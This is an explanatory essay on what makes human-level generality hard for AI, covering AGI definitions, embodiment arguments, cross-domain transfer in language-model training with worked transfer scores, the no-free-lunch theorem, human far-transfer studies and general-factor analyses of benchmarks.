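# Why human-level generality is hard: transfer, language, embodiment, culture, emotion and stress

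## What generality means, and three ways a missing ingredient could matter

Generality is competence across many kinds of task, including tasks that nobody prepared the learner for. People have a good deal of it. For example, a nurse who has never kept accounts or sailed a boat can start on either and be of some use within weeks. Researchers have wanted the same from computers since the 1950s, and a machine with human-level generality is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Many philosophers, cognitive scientists and engineers have argued that no machine will reach this level without something that people have and computers lack, such as a body, a culture, feelings, or the need to keep oneself going under stress. Other researchers think that enough data and computing will be sufficient, and some of them think AGI already exists.

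### Narrow and general systems

Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a standard example of a narrow system. It played chess better than almost anyone alive and could do nothing else. Even the first version of ChatGPT was a general system. It could explain a tax rule or write a short program, though often not very well. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rated such systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with skilled adults, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Deep Blue ranks near the top for performance among narrow systems. The ChatGPT of 2023 is at the lowest level of general AI, equal to an unskilled person or slightly better. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, gives a practical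 sign of narrowness, which is that a human usually has to reprogram the system when the task changes a little.

A system can also have many skills and still be poor at picking up new ones. If its builders supplied the practice for each skill beforehand, a long list of skills mostly reflects their effort. A tourist who had memorised phrasebooks in forty languages would beat most linguists on a test of those forty, but the linguists would do better on a new language. The AI researcher François Chollet made this point about machines in 2019, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) similarly argues that enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason. *Physical AI* (2026) applies the same caution to robots, noting that a larger repertoire of tasks does not by itself establish generality.

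In 2023 Goertzel thought that language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were still narrow in this sense. He proposed calling them "closed-scope" because they could handle only tasks of which the internet held examples, though that range was wider than any one person's. That description is now dated. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow for which the internet held no solution to copy. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof and another model then formalised and verified it. A proof is only one kind of task, though, and Goertzel remained unimpressed by OpenAI's newest public model. He told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that he could do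 everything it did, only more slowly.

### What the definitions include

No generally accepted test for AGI exists, as AGI Society points out, and people use the term loosely. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived but didn't define it. Fortune (2026) noted that in March he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Researchers' definitions are more careful, but they differ on whether a general intelligence has to be able to move physical objects, which matters a great deal here.

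In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. They break that thinking into ten components, such as working memory and on-the-spot reasoning, and give each a tenth of the total score. The components come from a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing new long-term memories. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they aim to measure the mind, not its sensors and actuators, so a machine with no body could score 100%.

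A framework from Google DeepMind is less clear about whether generality requires a body. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also list ten faculties and compare a system with a representative sample of adults on each. One faculty, "generation", covers every kind of output, including writing, speech, computer use and motor control. The framework leaves open how to combine these abilities into one score, so a bodiless system that writes excellent prose might pass or fail on generation depending on that choice. By contrast, *Physical AI* defines "physical AGI" as broad understanding joined to reliable action in the physical world, so a body is part of the definition.

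The older idea of AGI was closer to this last one. It included making a cup of coffee or fixing a car, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, and most of the field moved to narrower definitions when robotics lagged behind computing. The lag in robotics is a poor reason to decide that bodies do not matter to intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly objects that a definition limited to "cognitive tasks" seems to leave out walking, and so is not really general.

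None of these definitions requires feelings. Morris and colleagues explain that they don't require consciousness or the capacity to feel because they judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. Burnell and colleagues include social cognition and the expression of emotion in speech, but a system could show both without feeling anything. Someone who thinks feelings are necessary for generality therefore has to argue that a machine without them would fail at some task these definitions cover, or would never have learned to do it.

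### Transfer between tasks

Transfer is the change in performance on one task caused by learning another. For two tasks A and B, with everything else equal:

transfer from A to B = (score on B after learning A) − (score on B without learning A)

Near transfer is transfer between similar tasks, as when knowing Spanish helps someone learn Italian. Far transfer is transfer between dissimilar tasks. It would occur, for example, if chess lessons raised a child's marks in arithmetic. Transfer is negative when learning one task makes performance on another worse, as when a driver from Paris looks the wrong way before crossing a London street.

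Near and far transfer differ in degree, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between tasks. Two board games that look alike to a person may have little in common for a program. The subtraction also requires a score from a learner who never studied A. Psychologists can recruit a control group, but for a language model trained on much of the internet, there is seldom a comparable model trained without A. A good score on an unusual task is therefore weak evidence of far transfer until someone shows that the training text contained nothing like the task.

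### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its training usually has three stages.

The first and longest is text prediction. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would have given a higher probability to what actually came next. Training reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the piece that actually followed. This quantity is close to 0 when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. After trillions of such steps the network has learned far more than grammar, including some chemistry, because knowing chemistry makes the next word in a chemistry textbook easier to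 predict.

A network fresh from this stage continues text, so it may answer a question with a list of further questions. Developers correct this by fine-tuning it on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good replies, adjusting the weights in the same way. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as writing a program that has to pass certain checks, and a person or another piece of software scores the attempt. The scorer only has to recognise a good answer, so nobody has to write one beforehand. The training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely.

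After training, the weights usually stay fixed. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or "in-context", meaning from the input they receive while working. A model loses what it learned in context when the session ends, unless the harness, the software around the model, has saved notes. A network can go through all of these stages without having a body or anything of its own to lose.

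### Where the worry came from

People suspected that machines lack some human ingredient long before language models existed. In the early 1980s companies put their hopes in expert systems, programs made of rules written by human specialists. A medical one might contain a rule linking a stiff neck and a fever to meningitis. By the end of the decade those hopes had collapsed. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, explains that the programs often failed in new situations because the specialists had relied on common sense they were not aware of using, and so had never put it into the rules. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

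The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the optimism that came before such disappointments the first-step fallacy. This is the belief that every working program lies on a continuum that ends in true AI, so any improvement counts as progress. Mitchell repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who likened this belief to the first monkey to climb a tree claiming to be on its way to the moon. Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle was always common sense.

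Mitchell saw the same brittleness in the neural networks of 2021. They often learned statistical shortcuts that gave the right answers on the training data but failed elsewhere. She blamed the field's overconfidence on four fallacies, and the last, "intelligence is all in the brain", is the most relevant to missing ingredients. She countered it with findings that the brain's machinery for thinking has extensive links to its machinery for sensing and moving, and that people build many abstract ideas on bodily metaphors. She argued that emotions, desires and a sense of self seem to form one integrated system with human reasoning, and that it is not clear anyone can separate them.

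This is evidence about how human intelligence fits together. It doesn't settle whether a system built differently could have some of the parts without the others, which Mitchell listed among her open questions. Her machine examples are dated, because she was writing before ChatGPT, when the transfer of learning to new situations was, in her words, a "still-open problem" for machines. The essay is now more useful for its statement of the worry than for its description of what computers can do.

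### Three readings of "intelligence needs a body"

People who say that intelligence needs a body can mean different things, sometimes in the same paragraph. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, calls embodiment the foundation of general intelligence, predicts that systems with rich senses and room to explore will attain extensive abilities, and adds that embodied learners are more robust. One could accept the last claim and reject the first. It helps to separate constitutive, acquisition and efficiency claims, whether they are about embodiment, culture, feelings or stress.

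The constitutive claim is that a body is part of what general intelligence is, so a bodiless machine that matched people at everything else would still not qualify. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reject this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* In a passage discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that people would consider an alien who spoke only by radio intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, a reader of the philosophy site, objected that the article had defined AGI as doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling one's limbs is such a task, the alien fails. Another reader, Will Conner, replied that Hawking did have a body, and that many people care about bodies because general intelligence has to respond to feedback from its surroundings.

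Story's objection depends on the choice of definition. Conner's is more interesting, but it is a partial concession, because software can also get feedback from its surroundings. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) takes roughly that position, arguing that symbols need a connection to things in the agent's environment and that a digital agent could have one without a body.

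If the constitutive claim is only a decision about how to use words, no experiment can test it. It becomes testable once its defender says what the body does during thinking. If bodily processes carry out part of the reasoning, losing movement and sensation should impair reasoning of every kind, and paralysed people who think as well as before would refute the claim. A bodiless machine that handled unfamiliar problems as well as people do would also refute it, provided the defender had agreed to this test beforehand.

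The acquisition claim is that an agent can develop general intelligence only by learning with a body, even if it later loses the use of that body. The paralysed adult is not a counterexample to this claim, because they learned to think with a working body. Tan and Jaiswal hold in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that AGI requires embodiment. Morris and colleagues do not require an AGI to have physical skills, but they allow for a weaker version of the claim, that a system may need a body to acquire the knowledge behind some cognitive tasks.

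A single general system that had learned without a body would refute the acquisition claim. If that system were a language model, a defender of the claim could reply that it had learned indirectly from the experience of people with bodies, who wrote its training text. This may be true, but it changes the claim from "the learner needs a body" to "somebody needed a body", which is far harder to refute and much less of an obstacle to building the machine.

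The more modest efficiency claim is that a learner can do without a body but will need more data, computing or time. *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies*, which draws on newborn animals reared under controlled conditions and on embodied AI models, proposes a mechanism in which eyes, ears and skin filter raw input into structured patterns that a flexible brain learns from. The abstract could also support the acquisition claim, depending on whether a brain without such a filter would learn slowly or never.

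The efficiency claim could be true even if a bodiless machine succeeds, since the machine may have read a million times more than any child. A fair test would give two learners the same architecture and the same amount of data and computing, let only one of them act through a body, and measure how fast each improves on tasks that neither has practised. If the bodiless learner keeps up across a fair range of tasks and bodies, that would count against the efficiency claim. If it also reaches full generality, that would refute the acquisition claim.

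Researchers disagree about whether it would matter if a machine needed more data than a person to learn the same thing. Chen and colleagues argue that a chess player who took ten years to become a master is as good as one who took a single year. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet. Chollet's definition measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so by that definition a machine that needs far more experience than a person to learn the same thing is, to that extent, less intelligent.

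## Whether training in one domain improves performance in others

A learner that carries something over from old tasks needs less experience on a new one. For a long time, machines carried over almost nothing. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go with one learning method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so training on chess did not improve its play at Go. In 2022, the company trained a single network, Gato, on about 600 tasks, from playing Atari games to stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato showed that one network could hold many skills, but not that practising one of them improves the others. Since 2025, researchers have tested this directly in language models, usually by training a model on one subject and testing it on several. Practice in one subject often helps in another, but which subjects benefit, and by how much,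 varies between models.

### How learning carries over inside a network

At each small step of training, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the effect on the error of raising that weight slightly, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. Since a language model uses largely the same weights for every task, a step that lowers its error on task A also changes its error on task B. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, estimate that change with a standard approximation:

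error on B after the step ≈ error on B before the step − η (g_A · g_B)

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two tasks, η is the step size, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. In a toy network with two weights, let g_A be (2, 1) and g_B be (1, −1). The product is 2 − 1 = 1, so practice on A lowers the error on B. If g_B were (−1, 1), the product would be −1, and the same practice would raise the error on B.

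The approximation holds for one small step, and training takes hundreds, but it is still useful. Yang, Liu and colleagues used a program to choose which of six domains a model should practise next, based partly on how well each domain's gradients aligned with those of the others. The resulting models scored up to 2.8 percentage points higher than models whose domains were chosen only by where they were currently improving.

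The gradients from two tasks point in similar directions when both tasks rely on the same machinery in the network. Some of this machinery consists of features, which are patterns of activity that track something about the input, such as whether two quantities are in the same units. Physics and chemistry problems both need that feature, so physics practice that improves it should help with chemistry.

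Different domains can also share procedures. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) breaks reasoning into five core skills: calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and checking. To find the top speed of a block on a spring, for example, a solver recalls that energy is conserved, simulates the block's motion, calculates the speed and checks the units. Most of those steps would be just as useful for problems in other domains.

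Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, give an example of a reused procedure. They let Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, write and run Python programs while it worked. At first this lowered its score on a broad set of questions, which included physics, business and philosophy, from 60.4% to 52.3%. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on maths problems alone, and its score on the same set rose to 73.6%. Maths problems contain little about business or philosophy, so the model had presumably learned when a program would help and how to use the output.

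When the gradients for two tasks point in opposing directions, training on one worsens performance on the other, which is called interference. If training has moved on from the first task to the second, the damage to the first goes unrepaired and builds up into forgetting. Shortcuts of the kind Mitchell described can also block transfer. For example, if every training answer is a whole number, a network that always answers with a whole number is not penalized for this during training, but it fails when a question asks for a name.

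### A score for transfer

A gain of ten points means little without knowing how much there was to gain. One remedy is to divide by the gain from studying the test subject itself:

transfer score from A to B = (score on B after training on A − score on B before) ÷ (gain on B from training on B)

A score of 1 means that training on A improved performance on B as much as training on B did. A score of 0 means that training on A had no effect, and a negative score means that it made performance on B worse.

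Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, published figures that suit this calculation. In February 2026 they took the small model Qwen3-4B-Base and trained separate copies by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems each from maths, science, logic and puzzles. The logic problems were all of the knights-and-knaves type, in which some speakers always lie. Training in science raised the maths score from 41.8% to 62.6%, a gain of 20.8 points. Training in maths itself raised it from 40.6% to 66.3%, or 25.7 points. The transfer score from science to maths is therefore 20.8 ÷ 25.7 = 0.81. From maths to logic it is only 9.0 ÷ 76.6 = 0.12. The same sum for every pair gives this table:

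| Trained on | Tested on maths | Tested on science | Tested on logic | Tested on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Science | 0.81 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Logic | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Puzzles | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

Performance in maths improved with every kind of training, while logic and puzzles each improved mainly with training in that same domain. The top row shows that training in maths improved the other domains little, although Yang, Wang and colleagues describe mathematical reasoning as highly transferable.

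The 0.94 figure for transfer from logic to maths is suspiciously high, because five thousand puzzles about liars can't contain much algebra. Yang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had already read a great deal of maths during pretraining (the text-prediction stage), and that any reinforcement learning was enough to bring it out. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the replies, improved maths nearly as much as reinforcement learning on maths did. Gains in open-ended conversation were harder to get, because they required a model to score the replies and grew as the prompts became more open-ended.

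The science column has a different problem. The test, GPQA, has graduate-level questions with four options each, so guessing should score about 25%. The untrained model scored about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Maths training raised its score to 19.6%, still worse than guessing. The model may have learned to finish its answers properly without learning to reason better about science.

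### Forgetting, and the order of lessons

Yang, Wang and colleagues also trained models on one subject after another. In this separate evaluation, a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Further training in maths cut its science score by a third, to 25.4%. A model trained on maths first and science second scored 40.8%. The difference of two or three points between the science-only and maths-first models could be chance, but the thirteen-point drop after maths training probably isn't.

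Forgetting explains only part of the damage. A model trained on science, then maths, then logic scored 63.8% on logic, compared with 88.1% for a model trained on logic alone. No later training could have made the first model forget logic, so the earlier training seems to have left its weights in a state that made logic harder to learn.

### Whether maths helps elsewhere

Developers have used maths more than any other subject to train models to reason, because a program can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in maths had not carried the gains over to other subjects.

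To find out why, they trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems in two ways. One copy learned by reinforcement, with a reward whenever its final answer was right. Another learned by imitating a larger model. The researchers had the larger model write solutions, kept those with correct answers, and trained the smaller model to reproduce them word for word.

Both methods improved performance in maths. On AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, the score rose from 13.0% to 55.7% with reinforcement and to 52.0% with imitation. Outside maths, the programming score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% with reinforcement but fell to 21.9% with imitation. On a test of following instructions, the score went from 69.2% to 70.0% with reinforcement but fell to 42.3% with imitation.

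The usual explanation is that reinforcement works on the model's own attempts and makes the good ones more likely, so the model stays close to what it was, while imitation pushes it towards another model's wording, whether or not that wording suits it. Huan and colleagues measured how far the activity inside each copy had drifted from the original. On maths questions, it drifted 8.5 units with reinforcement and 19.2 with imitation. But this drift can't be the whole explanation, because on tasks that need little reasoning, where imitation did the most damage, the figures were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2.

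Other work mostly agrees that reinforcement does less harm than imitation. Bai and colleagues found that it kept the five core skills in better balance, although neither method transferred much to tasks that need little reasoning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its gains on other maths tests, which are a fairly near form of transfer, came during the reinforcement stage and not during imitation.

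In October 2026 Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), repeated the maths experiment with a second family of models. They gave 48,000 maths problems to Qwen3-14B-Base and to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, using reinforcement learning with the same settings. These are the scores before and after, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
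| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Outside maths, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on all of these tests, so maths training helped planning in one model but not in the other. I would not attribute this to model family alone, because Gemma had already been through instruction training and Qwen had not.

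 Gemma also gained only two points in maths, so it had less to carry over.

The measured gain also depends on the starting score. In this experiment the untrained Qwen scored 54.3% on the planning test, but the same model scored 10.7% when Huan and colleagues tested it. After maths training the scores were almost the same, at 66.1% and 65.4%. The gain was therefore about 12 points in this experiment and 55 in Huan and colleagues' study, apparently because the two groups tested the untrained model differently.

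Models trained by imitation again did badly outside maths. Qwen's score for using tools fell from 30.9% to 4.1%, and Gemma got worse on every test outside maths. On one science test both fell to exactly zero, which looks more like a failure to answer in the expected form than a loss of all knowledge. But Qwen also learned far more maths from imitation this time, scoring 63.0% on AIME 2024 against 33.1% with reinforcement. Some of the extra forgetting may simply be because imitation changed the model more.

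Cheng, Huang and colleagues attribute both the gains and the losses to a change in which methods a model uses. Suppose that, before maths training, a model tries algebra on a planning question 20% of the time, lists every case 30% of the time, and works backwards from the goal 50% of the time, and that the training favours algebra and listing cases equally. In the limiting case of their theory, the trained model uses only those two methods, in their old proportions, so it lists cases 30 ÷ (20 + 30) = 60% of the time. If the question needs a list of cases, the success rate doubles. If it needs working backwards, the success rate falls from 50% to zero, because the model no longer uses a method it could still carry out.

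There is some evidence that maths training narrows the range of methods a model uses. On 240 questions, with 16 answers to each, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the untrained model's 16 answers, though more sampling might have produced it. The theory also assumes that the model's internal features stay fixed, so it can describe changes in how the model uses existing features but not the learning of new ones.

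### What counts as new to a model that has read the internet

Researchers disagree about which subjects most improve performance in others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which calculates guaranteed minimum scores, ranks maths first among four domains, with a gain of 25.9 points on general reasoning. Yang, Liu and colleagues found maths among the least helpful of six. Training on maths raised scores on simulation (predicting what a process will do) by 5.0 points, while training on reading tables raised them by 14.6. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), maths training helped with puzzles but often made programming worse. These studies used different models and tests, and a transfer score applies only to a particular model and pair of tests, so there may be no general ranking.

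Whether training in one domain improves performance in another may depend more on what the model saw in pretraining than on the subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Performance in maths, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text, improved with training in other domains. Logic, simulation and table problems are rarer in that text and needed training in their own domain. On this view, much of the apparent transfer to maths is the model recovering maths it had already learned. The paper also cites earlier reports that reinforcement learning can raise scores even with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, which can hardly be teaching the model the subject.

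Most developers do not publish their pretraining text, so it is hard to check what a model was trained on. Errors in a dataset can sometimes provide evidence. While cleaning their data, Cheng, Hao and colleagues found problems on which a weak model matched the official answer more often than a strong one did. The official answer was often wrong, and they suspect that the weak model had memorised the faulty question and answer together.

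A low score does not prove that a task is new to a model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that, before maths training, Qwen succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts at a puzzle called BoxNet. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 34% of them at least once. Maths training raised these figures to 9.9% and 51%, so the model succeeded more often and solved a wider range of problems.

"New" can therefore mean several things. A newly generated knights-and-knaves puzzle is new as text, but the method for solving it has been in puzzle books for decades. A task might also present familiar content in a strange format, or need a combination of methods that nobody has written down. Test designers can reduce overlap with the training data by writing problems after a model's training has ended, or by inventing puzzles unlike those in print, as the ARC tests try to do. No such test can show that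 the training data contained nothing similar, so novelty is best treated as a matter of degree.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Yann LeCun and three colleagues, argues that true generality is impossible in principle. It bases this partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. According to the theorem, if every possible way of sorting a set of items into two classes is equally likely, every learning method has an average accuracy of 50% on items it was not trained on (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2023).

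Suppose there are ten mushrooms, each edible or poisonous, and a learner has been told which kind eight of them are. The other two have four possible combinations, which we assume are equally likely whatever the first eight were like. Any guess about those two gets one right on average, so a learner who looks for patterns in the first eight does no better than one who bets against those patterns.

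No method can therefore learn without some assumption about the world. The theorem does not rule out one method doing well on all the tasks people care about, because those tasks are not a random sample of all conceivable tasks. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the theorem's assumption absurd for real situations, since it makes random data as likely as structured data.

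Goldblum and colleagues measure the structure in data using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Among all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. Real datasets compress far more than that. They also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned, with guarantees on their accuracy. This is good evidence that one learning method can work in many domains, but weaker evidence for transfer, because the method could start from scratch in each.

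LeCun and his co-authors also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over endless tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist should beat it. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but transfer lets tasks use the same resources. When Yang, Wang and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of maths, science and logic, it scored 95.4% on logic, against 88.1% for a model trained only on logic, and 40.0% on science, against 38.3% for a model trained only on science. It scored about two points lower than the maths-only model on maths. The resource argument has some merit where tasks interfere with each other, but it can't be used to predict how much they will interfere.

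The dispute became public in December 2025, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on X. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, but accepted that the theorem constrains finite systems. Hassabis thinks a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that nobody has enough of these, and that people seem general to themselves only because they can't see their blind spots. They may be right, but a machine doesn't need abilities that no human has to match human generality. It matters more how well people transfer what they learn among the tasks they can do.

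### Transfer in people

Training in one domain improves people's performance in others less than teachers have often hoped. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles, and found that the improvement carried over only partly to other sizes and shapes. They concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share elements. This is similar to the explanation that transfer in a neural network happens when tasks share machinery.

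Chess is a popular test case. *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* explains that people hope chess lessons will improve maths because the game exercises memory, reasoning and concentration, and children who are strong in these tend to be good at maths. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, seemed to support this. *Your move* reports that it covered 24 studies, with 2,788 young people who learned chess and 2,433 who did not. The chess groups did better by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 63% of the comparison group.

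*Your move* presents this as evidence that chess skills transfer. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* gives a more cautious reading of the same result, because most of the studies had no active control group, in which children spend the same time on some other new activity. Without one, the gain might come from the excitement of a new teacher and a new game.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled studies of training in chess, music and working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. All three kinds of training showed small to moderate benefits, but better-designed studies found smaller ones. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) put the overall far transfer from cognitive training at zero, with little real difference between types of training. *Psychological perspectives on expertise* mentions an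 experiment that found no benefit to attention or memory from video games, even in expert players, and another in which computer exercises improved people's bookkeeping. Gobet and Sala attribute the occasional apparent success to sampling error and other artefacts.

The neural network experiments need active controls too. Reinforcement learning on chat prompts is close to an active control for maths training, and it improved maths performance by nearly as much. Some of the impressive transfer scores in language models may therefore be like the early chess results, where almost any new activity might have helped.

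If far transfer is weak in people, then weak far transfer in a machine is poor evidence that the machine lacks something people have. A model that learns maths without getting better at logic puzzles is much like a child who learns chess without getting better at arithmetic. Human generality must then come largely from something other than far transfer. A nurse who takes up bookkeeping can already read, count and ask a colleague for help, and near transfer from thousands of ordinary tasks may help her more than far transfer from any one of them.

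The human studies add weeks or months of practice to a mind that already has years of experience, so they can't measure what those years contributed. Machine studies that add a short course of reinforcement learning to a pretrained model also can't measure what the model gained from pretraining. Broad early experience might transfer widely even if later training does not.

People do seem better than models at keeping what they know. Researchers debate whether the benefit of chess lessons is small or zero, but nobody expects the lessons to lower a child's science marks by a third, as maths training lowered the model's in the February 2026 experiment. People are not known to be good at far transfer from specific training, so someone who thinks that generality depends on a body, a culture or feelings would do better to argue that this ingredient helps people learn new tasks quickly, or keep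 old skills while they do.

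## Whether abilities in different domains rise together

Besides training one model and measuring what carries over, researchers can compare many finished models to see whether those better at one thing are also better at everything else. Psychologists have compared people this way for over a century, and their methods and disputes apply quite directly to machines.

### The general factor in people

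In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that every test draws to some degree on a single general ability, which he called *g*:

score = loading × general ability + specific part

Scores and general ability are measured in standard deviations from the average. The loading, usually between 0 and 1, is how strongly the test depends on general ability. The specific part is whatever is unique to that test, including luck, and is unrelated to the specific parts of other tests.

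If the model is right, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.5 for spotting differences between pictures. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, vocabulary and pictures at 0.45, and arithmetic and pictures at 0.40. A researcher sees only these correlations and has to calculate the loadings from them. The square of the vocabulary loading is 0.72 × 0.45 ÷ 0.40 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The squared loadings are the shares of variance that general ability accounts for, which are 81%, 64% and 25% in the three tests, or 57% on average.

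Three tests aren't really enough to check the model, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. With four tests, the model has to reproduce six correlations with only four loadings, so it can fail to fit the data.

Many researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. This sum, called the first component, also picks up some of the specific parts, so here it would capture 69% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the first component typically captures 40% to 60% in people, and that *g* strongly predicts job performance and educational attainment.

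This pattern could arise without a single general ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed that overlap in the skills that tests use is enough to produce it. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated small skills and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 skills and correlate at about 0.5. Later theorists have suggested that abilities also rise together because they help one another grow. For example, reading widely improves vocabulary, and a better vocabulary makes reading easier.

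### Models in place of people

The same analysis can be applied to AI models, using benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) as the tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank on a maths benchmark as to its rank on another coding benchmark.

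Because the benchmarks agree so well, Epoch AI combines them into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This method is close to Spearman's, with a curve that keeps scores between 0 and 100%. It can rank two models that never took the same benchmark, provided other models' results connect the benchmarks they took. Some scores come from outside sources, which generally did not use the same harness for every model, so part of the difference between two models' scores may be due to their harnesses.

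A single capability score misses some differences between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component of the index's data captures about half the variance, and the second is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that rank high on the second component are good at long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The top five were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, hence "Claudiness".

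*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, from April 2026, found a much stronger general factor. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, programming and graduate science. After this component was removed, competition maths scores still rose with graduate science scores, and school arithmetic scores with programming scores, but models that did relatively well on one pair tended to do relatively poorly on the other. The paper takes this as evidence that models also specialise.

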